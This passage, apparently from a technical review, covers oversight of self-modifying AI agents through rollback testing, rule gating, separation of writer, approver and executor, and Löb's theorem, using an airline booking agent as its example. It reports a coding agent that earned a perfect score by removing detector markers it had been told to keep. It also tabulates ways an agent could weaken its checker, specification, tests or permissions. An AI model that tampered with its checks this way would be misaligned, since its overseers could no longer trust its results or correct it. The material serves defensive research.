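For example, an edit might raise a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds. The new state contains only the 60, so the capture program has to save the 30. A recovery program that always writes 30 would work here but fail on a harness where the timeout had been 45. If the setting didn't exist before the edit, the recovery program should delete it.

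EvoUndo therefore tests recovery from many starting states. The model that writes the programs gets detailed feedback on 10 of these states. Another 40 are hidden. Half of the hidden states are variations on familiar ones, and half have structural differences, such as a network address that is already in use. The comparison ignores details like timestamps, but everything outside the edit's declared effects must be exactly as it was. The harness determines the effects independently, so leaving an effect out of the edit's declaration doesn't exempt it from the test.

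Sah and colleagues had the model gpt-oss-120b write one edit for each of 600 tasks. Of these edits, 122 didn't work, 281 worked and passed the recovery test, and 197 worked but failed it. So 41 percent of the working edits could not be reliably reversed, and a test that checked only whether edits worked would have accepted them.

Many of the 197 edits failed because the language for writing recovery programs was too limited. The basic language could restore settings, prompts, tools and routing. A fixed procedure with access to the original states could use it to write valid recoveries for only 48 of the edits. An extended language could also restore files, network connections, event listeners and middleware (the chain of components that process each request in order), and could combine several recovery steps in a fixed order. With this language, the procedure recovered 191 of the edits. It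 missed the other six because of flaws in its own method, so they may be recoverable too.

The model then had up to four attempts to repair each recovery program. The table shows how many of the 197 it fixed.

| Feedback after a failed attempt | Basic language | Extended language |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the failure | 0 | 180 |
| Exact locations and differences | 38 | 167 |

Exact feedback improved repair in the basic language but slightly worsened it in the extended one. The decline did not recur in a smaller test with Qwen3.8-27B, which was much less successful overall. With general feedback, Qwen3.8-27B repaired 18 of 48 edits that needed the extended language, while gpt-oss-120b repaired 47 of the same 48.

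Scoped snapshots, a simpler method that saves only the values an edit touches, did better than EvoUndo. On 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues applied an edit, made a second legitimate change and then tried to undo only the first. The scoped snapshot succeeded all 300 times when the second change was in a different part of the harness and 159 times when it was in the same part. EvoUndo succeeded 243 and 131 times, and never where the scoped snapshot failed. Restoring a full copy of the old state always erased the second change. The airline should use scoped snapshots for anything it can save and restore exactly. A generated recovery program makes more sense for things like live connections, although the experiments don't show that it works better there. Neither method can reverse actions outside the harness, such as sent emails.

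### Is 19 out of 20 enough?

EvoUndo accepts a recovery program if it works in all 10 visible states and in at least 19 of the 20 hidden states in each group. The aim is to be confident that recovery works at least 85 percent of the time. For 19 successes in 20, the standard approximation for a 95 percent confidence interval gives a lower limit of

$$0.95 - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{20}} \approx 0.854$$

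which just passes. But this approximation is unreliable for small samples with success rates close to 100 percent. For 20 successes in 20 it gives a lower limit of exactly 1, as if 20 successes proved that recovery could never fail.

An exact limit comes from finding the success rate $p$ at which 19 or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

$$20\,p^{19}(1 - p) + p^{20} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.751$$

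So 19 successes in 20 are compatible with a recovery rate of only 75 percent. Even 20 successes in 20 give an exact lower limit of 83.2 percent, so 20 states are too few to establish 85 percent at this confidence level. The airline could require 34 successes in 35 instead.

The accepted edits did better than the rule required. Sah and colleagues report that no accepted program scored exactly 19 in both groups, so each worked in at least 39 of the 40 hidden states. The exact lower confidence limit for 39 out of 40 is 0.868. But the model saw summary scores from the hidden states between attempts, so the final test wasn't entirely independent of the earlier attempts.

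In a separate experiment, the researchers withheld all hidden results from the model. When it could practise on only two visible states, 179 programs passed on those states, but 30 of them failed the hidden test. With 20 visible states, 105 programs passed and all of them also passed the hidden test, but the stricter requirement rejected 47 others that would have passed it. An airline might want a target higher than 85 percent, which allows roughly one rollback in seven to fail.

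### Keeping a new rule on probation

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether the harness should keep an edit, whereas EvoUndo tests whether it can remove one. When the harness detects a failure, the agent writes itself a rule in plain language. The rule takes effect immediately but remains provisional until a gate outside the agent's control receives evidence that the rule helps.

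Where possible, the gate replays up to three past failures and two protected cases (past sessions with some good scores). The rule must improve at least one failure by 0.05 and must not lower any measured score by 0.05 or more. Like the two-gate rule, this test requires gains on failures and limits losses elsewhere, but five sessions are far too few for a statistical guarantee.

The researchers compared agents with and without the harness in 16 pairs of runs, covering three benchmarks and four models. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. Replay led to 383 of the rejections, and 211 of those rules had fixed the original failure but damaged something that used to work. A test of the original failure alone would have accepted all 211. The true number of harmful rules was probably higher, because the gate checked at most two protected cases at a time.

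If replay isn't possible, the gate monitors the next three sessions, with no protected cases. This is a weak test. When no history exists, the gate defaults to a past failure rate of 100 percent, so one clean session out of three is enough to keep the rule. If the failure actually occurs in half of all sessions and the new rule does nothing, the gate will still keep the rule 87.5 percent of the time. On Terminal-Bench, where replay was impossible, the gate rejected no rules in four runs.

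Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences were too large to attribute to chance. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test a harness that keeps every proposed rule, so the results don't show how much the gate contributed. Running the harness cost 1.72 times as much as running the agent alone, and tasks took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

Rules that pass individually can also do harm together. In one run, the agent scored slightly higher than the unmodified version during the first quarter of its tasks, when it had an average of 13 active rules. By the last quarter it had 70 and scored 0.016 lower than the unmodified version. The rules may have conflicted, or the agent may have had too much text to read. The harness also retests the whole set of rules, but only on stored cases and only for drops of at least 0.05, so it couldn't detect a small decline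 spread over many tasks. The airline could limit the number of active rules and occasionally compare the whole set with having no learned rules.

### Releasing a lasting edit

The booking agent's new rebooking plan could go through the following steps before it replaces the old one.

1. Try the plan in a sandbox with simulated tools, using the requests that prompted the edit and some that used to succeed. Save the old values of everything the edit touches, and test its removal from several starting states.
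2. Freeze the plan and compare it with the current version and a fixed older one on fresh requests. Choose the sample size and the required gain beforehand, and count every candidate tested so far.
3. Check the frozen version against the flown-check rule and the other invariants. Test its responses to harmful requests separately. A violation ends the release, however large the gain.
4. Use the plan for a small share of real requests, with the monitor on and a low refund limit. Send similar requests to the old version for comparison, and pause other lasting edits so that they don't affect the results.
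5. If a stopping condition is met, send new requests to the old version and remove the edit. Cases already in progress can finish, move to the old plan or go to a person.

The fresh test should include some corrections from staff. Wang, Dorchen and Jin argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) that a system that modifies itself can keep performing well while becoming harder to correct. For example, an edit might make the booking agent give less weight to staff notes than to its own past successes. Ordinary requests wouldn't reveal this, but the airline could give both versions the same correction and check whether each applies it to new cases.

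Rolling back to the old rebooking plan does not undo everything the edit influenced. While the new plan was in use, the agent may have saved notes based on its results or copied part of it into another plan. The harness needs a record of what came from each edit so that it can remove or recheck those items. The agent may also learn the same mistake again from its old traces, so the airline should repeat the test that exposed the problem once the agent has started making lasting edits again. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing material derived from an edit or on testing agents after they resume learning.

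## Keeping the checker out of the agent's reach

The checks before a release work only if the booking agent can't change whatever is used to evaluate its new plan. An agent with write access to its checker can get any plan accepted, and it doesn't need a hostile motive to do so. If its task is to make a failing check pass, editing the check may take fewer steps than repairing the plan.

### Changing the standard instead of the plan

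If the agent's new plan runs the flown check but cancels the reservation regardless of the result, any of these edits would let the plan pass verification.

| What the agent edits | Example | Why the plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| The checker | A prover timeout now counts as a successful proof | Nobody has proved anything about the plan |
| The specification | The flown-check rule no longer requires the answer "none" | The plan satisfies the weaker rule |
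| The test data | The tests no longer include passengers who have already flown | No test reaches the fault |
| The permissions | The agent gains direct access to the airline's server | A helper tool can cancel without calling the cancel tool |

A weakened specification is especially hard to notice. If $\varphi$ is the flown-check rule and $\varphi'$ is the same rule without the condition on the answer, then $\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi'$, so every plan that used to pass still passes, and rerunning those plans won't reveal the change. To detect it, the airline also needs to test the checker on bad plans that it must reject, including one that ignores the answer to the flown check.

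Eisenach and colleagues describe this weakness in L3M, an Amazon harness that comes with theorems about its own code. One theorem is that a new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's. If an agent editing L3M's source code removes this limit, the proof fails and the harness doesn't build, unless the agent also weakens the theorem's statement. Adding a false assumption can also make the harness build. The agent could also leave the statement unchanged and redefine "exceeds" so that no grant ever exceeds another.

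Eisenach and colleagues therefore want someone other than the agent to hold the specification and the evaluation criteria, and to judge every candidate against them. The judge must also examine the assumptions behind each proof. L3M works these out from the proof itself, so an author can't hide an assumption by leaving it out of the description.

### A perfect score without a solution

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) documents a case in which a self-modifying coding agent, which keeps an archive of its variants, evaded its checker. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to use the agent to fix a fault in its language model, which sometimes wrote out the result of a tool call it had never made. They scored each variant on how well it avoided this, with a maximum of 2. Over 150 rounds, one variant reached 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications, without fixing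 the fault, by removing the markers that the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent. They found this kind of cheating happened more often when the agent could see the code, so hiding it helped but wasn't enough. The agent changed its own logging, which supplied the detector's evidence, and never edited the detector itself. The airline therefore has to protect the evidence as well as the checker. The harness should record each tool call and its result directly, without relying on a log that the agent's code writes.

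In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which helped build the system, credits the discovery to the record of every change in each variant's ancestry. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a part that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. In their experiments, the process that chose which variants to develop further was already fixed, but they would like future versions to edit it. That would give an agent some control over which of its descendants are developed further.

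Tampering matters more in an agent that keeps its edits. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) audits changes to harness code across versions, because later versions inherit a compromised component and the damage can compound. An airline that finds a tampered edit in its agent has to recheck every version descended from it, even those whose own edits were harmless.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a firmer boundary between agent and checker. The agent writes mathematical proofs in Lean and can rewrite its own workflow, prompts and tools. A fixed runtime rechecks each proof against the original problem statement instead of relying on the agent's reports of success. It rejects placeholders for missing proofs, and commands that could substitute a different theorem. The agent's code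 runs in a separate process on a copy of its workspace. If the runtime detects a change to the verifier's files, it reverts or rejects the change and records it.

The agent could still improve substantially. After 15 generations it solved 45.1 percent of 244 problems it had never practised on, up from 12.7 percent. But the verifier guaranteed only that the proofs were correct, not that each generation was better than the last. One agent from the ninth generation solved just 11.9 percent of the same problems. Selection had favored agents that did well on the practice problems, and only a separate test revealed the decline.

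Li and colleagues contrast their design with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which lets the evaluators change along with the agents and is meant for tasks where there may be no fixed standard of correctness. The airline's flown-check rule has a fixed standard, but its replies to upset customers don't, so staff will have to revise how they judge those replies. They can do this without giving the agent write access to the evaluation.

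### One party writes, another approves and a third runs

Many operating systems prevent a page of memory from being both writable and executable, so that an attacker who writes data there can't run it as code. Eisenach and colleagues apply the same rule to the authority each party holds. One party writes a file but can't run it. A second approves the file's exact contents by storing a hash of them. A third runs only approved contents, can't change them, and writes its results to a new directory.

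In L3M, an agent may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building software, but only a person can approve it. The approval covers the Makefile, the files it includes by name and the scripts it calls. L3M stores the approval where no agent session can write. The model can't supply arguments when the Makefile runs, so it can't use them to change what the approved commands do.

The airline could handle changes to its checker in the same way. Suppose the departures system starts returning "clear" instead of "none", and the checker begins to reject every cancellation plan. The airline asks an agent to write the repair. (Real hashes are much longer than the ones below.)

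1. The agent edits a copy of the checker and its rule. It changes "none" to "clear", but it also makes a timeout count as "clear", because one of the tests kept timing out. It has no permission to install the result.
2. The harness freezes the files and calculates their hash, `7c1e`. A member of the security staff reads the frozen copy, notices the timeout and refuses.
3. The agent removes that line, and the new frozen copy has the hash `a94b`. A separate process tests it on the airline's collections of good and bad plans. The staff member reads the results and approves `a94b`.
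4. The agent then corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, which changes the hash to `03d8`. The executor refuses to install this version, although the change is harmless, because nobody has approved it.
5. The executor makes its own copy of the approved version, confirms that the copy's hash is `a94b`, and installs it. The agent can't write to the installed copy.

As with a tool, the hash has to cover everything the checker depends on, including its settings and the definitions that the rule uses. If the checker loads a file whose name it computes at runtime, a hash of the files named in its code will miss that file. The build needs protection too, because compiler plugins and build scripts can run code before the checker itself starts. L3M therefore separates building and running into three stages. The first downloads public libraries without access to the private source code. The second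 compiles the source and the third runs the result, both without a network connection.

This separation depends on the permissions that enforce it. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with L3M's unrestricted shell could reach its own grant in a single command, and only the review of that command could stop it. A hash shows which bytes someone approved, but not whether they understood them. If the approver is a language model, comments in the file might persuade it to approve a bad edit. The airline can reduce that risk by having a person approve changes to the checker, which should be much rarer than changes to plans.

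### What stays in the trusted base

Even with these precautions, the guarantee that the agent follows the flown-check rule assumes the correctness of several things:

- the people who write the rules and approve changes, and the accounts they use
- the rule itself and the tool contracts behind it, including what "clear" means
- the checker, the monitor and the part of the harness that records traces
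- the hash function, the store of approvals and the executor
- the compiler, operating system and hardware that all of these run on

Statistical tests add the sample of requests, and whatever decides whether each request succeeded, to the trusted base. L3M's trusted base also includes everyday programs such as Git, the certificates that identify websites and the model provider's interface. The language model's judgment, the agent's plans and the web pages it reads are outside the base, so the airline can assume the worst about them. The airline still has to examine everything in the base, since a bug in any part of it can invalidate a guarantee even if the agent has no access to that part.

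### An agent that proves its own rewrites

People are slow to approve changes, so it would be convenient if the agent could safely replace its own checker. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design for this in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and its goal, which is to maximize a utility function. Its proof searcher systematically tries programs that produce proofs. When the searcher finds a proof that a rewrite would be useful, the machine carries out the rewrite.

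A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) explains that this includes rewrites that destroy its proof searcher. Each rewrite is optimal in the sense that the machine must first prove that switching now is better than continuing to search for an alternative. But this depends on the axioms being true and the goal being the right one. A machine with the goal "complete as many cancellations as possible" might find a valid proof that it should remove the flown check.

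Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to a real AI system are beneficial, so their Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead.

### Why an agent can't vouch for its own theory

Even an agent that is excellent at finding proofs faces a further difficulty, which comes from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this difficulty in agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which approve further ones, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

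Let $T$ be the theory, or system of axioms and rules, in which an agent $A$ writes its proofs. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Agent $A$ takes an action only after finding a proof in $T$ that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor, $B$, which follows the same rule. By examining $B$'s code, $A$ can prove that $B$ acts only on proofs:

$$B \text{ does } a \;\Rightarrow\; \Box\,\text{safe}(a)$$

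To conclude that $B$'s actions are safe, $A$ also needs to prove that whatever $T$ proves safe really is safe:

$$\Box\,\text{safe}(a) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{safe}(a)$$

Anyone who relies on $T$ already believes this. But by Löb's theorem, if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$. So if $T$ proved the missing step for every action, it would prove every action safe, including cancelling every reservation in the system.

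The theorem applies to theories that can express arithmetic and reason about their own proofs in the usual way. This requires three conditions. If $T$ proves $\varphi$, it also proves $\Box\varphi$. It proves $\Box(\varphi \Rightarrow \psi) \Rightarrow (\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \Box\psi)$, and it proves $\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \Box\Box\varphi$. Now suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$. Using the same kind of self-reference as Gödel, we can construct a sentence $\psi$ for which $T$ proves

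$$\psi \iff (\Box\psi \Rightarrow \varphi)$$

The rest of the proof takes five steps.

1. $T$ proves $\psi \Rightarrow (\Box\psi \Rightarrow \varphi)$. By the first two conditions, it also proves $\Box\psi \Rightarrow (\Box\Box\psi \Rightarrow \Box\varphi)$.
2. The third condition gives $\Box\psi \Rightarrow \Box\Box\psi$, so $T$ proves $\Box\psi \Rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
3. We assumed that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$, so it proves $\Box\psi \Rightarrow \varphi$.
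4. That is the right side of the equivalence, so $T$ proves $\psi$. By the first condition, it also proves $\Box\psi$.
5. From steps 3 and 4, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

If $\varphi$ is a contradiction, such as $0 = 1$, the theorem implies that a consistent $T$ can't prove its own consistency.

The problem would remain even if every safe action had a short proof, because $A$ needs a general statement about proofs it hasn't seen. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes approving a particular action from giving another agent general permission to act. $A$ can approve a particular action by checking its proof, but to give $B$ general permission, it has to affirm in advance every judgment that $B$ might make. A Gödel machine has the same problem if its only argument for a new proof searcher is that the searcher will act on proofs in the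 old theory.

### Proposed ways around the obstacle

One proposal is to give each successor a weaker theory. The theories are built up from a base theory $T_0$, where $T_{n+1}$ is $T_n$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_5$ can approve a successor that uses $T_4$, which can approve one that uses $T_3$, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because no theory has to prove that its own theorems are true. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and after five replacements the agent has reached $T_0$ and can't approve another in this way.

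*Paradoxes of rational agency* reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that let each agent in an infinite sequence approve its successor without any agent falling below a chosen level of deductive power. Because of Löb's theorem, an agent still can't use this argument to approve a successor with exactly its own theory. Someone has to design the sequence of theories before the first agent starts.

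Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when combined with self-referential sentences and the assumptions behind Löb's theorem. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem. Since the theorem's proof uses only the three conditions and a self-referential sentence, any such logic must give up or weaken at least one of them. Its users must then show that it still supports the reasoning they need.

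Probabilities offer a different kind of escape. An agent might believe that $B$'s actions are very probably safe without being able to prove that they always are. In one form of probabilistic reflection, if the agent's probability for $\varphi$ lies strictly between $a$ and $b$, the agent is certain that it does:

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\bigl(a < P(\varphi) < b\bigr) = 1$$

The agent then knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. Mathematicians have proved that such probabilities exist, but no program can compute them all. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties in their successors. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that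 maximize expected utility.

The airline would also have to accept a small risk at each replacement, as with statistical tests of edits, and these risks add up. The accumulated risk might be acceptable for the quality of replies, but the flown-check rule is supposed to hold every time.

In principle, a program can carry out logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a simulated market and adjusts them as it finds more proofs. In the long run, it comes to trust its own future probabilities. But the theory doesn't specify how long this takes, so the airline couldn't tell whether its agent had reached that point. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Moreover, trusting one's own future beliefs is easier than approving a successor with different code. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists a post on the subject called "Logical Inductor Tiling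 and Why it's Hard".

### How a fixed checker avoids the obstacle

The obstacle disappears if the airline keeps one checker, $V$, and requires a proof in $T$ for every edit. The booking agent can then rewrite its plans, its tools and its method of searching for proofs. Its successor can come up with ideas by guessing or by using a stronger theory. None of this affects the check, because $V$ examines only the finished proof.

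The people who install $V$ assume that any safety statement it will check is true if $T$ proves it, just as they assume that the hardware works. Nobody has to prove in $T$ that everything $T$ proves is true. If the starting version is safe and each accepted edit has a correct proof that it preserves safety, every later version is safe by induction. The agent never has to show that its successor will judge edits correctly, because the successor can't approve its own edits.

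*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests the same division of labor, in which the second agent becomes a theorem-proving assistant that can't act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting the code it may rewrite. A comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* proposes that each agent prove only that its successors will keep requiring proofs in the original theory, but notes that no agent in the series could then improve its basic logic. Another comment, on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, argues for keeping the top level of a learning algorithm fixed because this may make the system's properties easier to prove while the rest becomes very powerful.

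The airline can even let the agent replace $V$ in one limited way. Suppose the agent writes a faster checker, $V'$, and proves in $T$ that it accepts nothing that $V$ would reject:

$$\forall e.\quad V'(e) = \text{accept} \;\Rightarrow\; V(e) = \text{accept}$$

This compares two programs and doesn't require $T$ to prove that its own theorems are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out. If $V$ verifies the proof, the airline can install $V'$, and later replacements can follow the same rule. This way, the agent can make its checker faster or stricter, but never more permissive.

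### Improvements that a fixed checker rules out

The agent therefore can't add an axiom that would let it prove more edits safe, even if the axiom is true. It also can't correct a checker that wrongly rejects good edits, because the corrected version would accept something that $V$ rejects. People have to make both kinds of change.

A fixed checker also misses edits whose benefits it can't prove. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show this with a simple score that gives a program 1 if it finishes and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. To prove that a new program is an improvement, the checker may need to prove that the old one runs forever. No fixed proof system of the usual kind can do this for every program that runs forever, and Moser and colleagues conclude that the checker will miss infinitely many real improvements.

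A cleverer automatic test can't recover all of these without making mistakes. Suppose the old agent scores 0, and `gate` is a test that always finishes. Someone who knows how the test works could submit this program, which can refer to its own code:

```
candidate():
    if gate(old_agent, candidate) == accept:
        output 0
    else:
        output 1
```

The candidate scores 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so it is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it. So no gate that always finishes can accept every improvement and nothing else. Moser and colleagues prove that adding randomness doesn't help if the gate must be right at least two thirds of the time on every candidate. Hiding the gate makes the bad candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. These are worst-case results, so a gate can still work well on the edits an agent actually proposes.

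One way to avoid the trap is to score programs only on what they do within a time limit. The gate can then run each of a finite number of candidates and compare their scores. A candidate that runs the gate inside itself won't finish in time. But the score doesn't count anything a program does after the limit.

For example, suppose a rebooking plan handles all ten kinds of request correctly but always takes longer than the test allows, so its measured score is 0. Each new version handles one more kind within the time limit and stops handling another altogether. After five accepted edits, the measured score has risen to 5, but the plan can handle only five kinds of request. Moser and colleagues prove that this can happen with any even number of tasks, and it requires neither self-reference nor tampering. They recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal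 the loss if the limit is long enough.

These theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a computer program that must always give an answer. People can still misjudge edits, but they can use information from outside the test, such as complaints from passengers whose requests the new plan no longer handles.

People also need to be able to correct the agent after it has changed. Wang and colleagues warned that self-modifying agents can become harder to correct, and one cause they list is the agent's control over which edits to accept. The airline should therefore keep the acceptance rule outside the agent's control and let staff change it through the same process of writing, approval and installation. When staff tighten a rule, the harness has to recheck the agent's saved plans before using them again, because the old approvals don't cover the new requirement.
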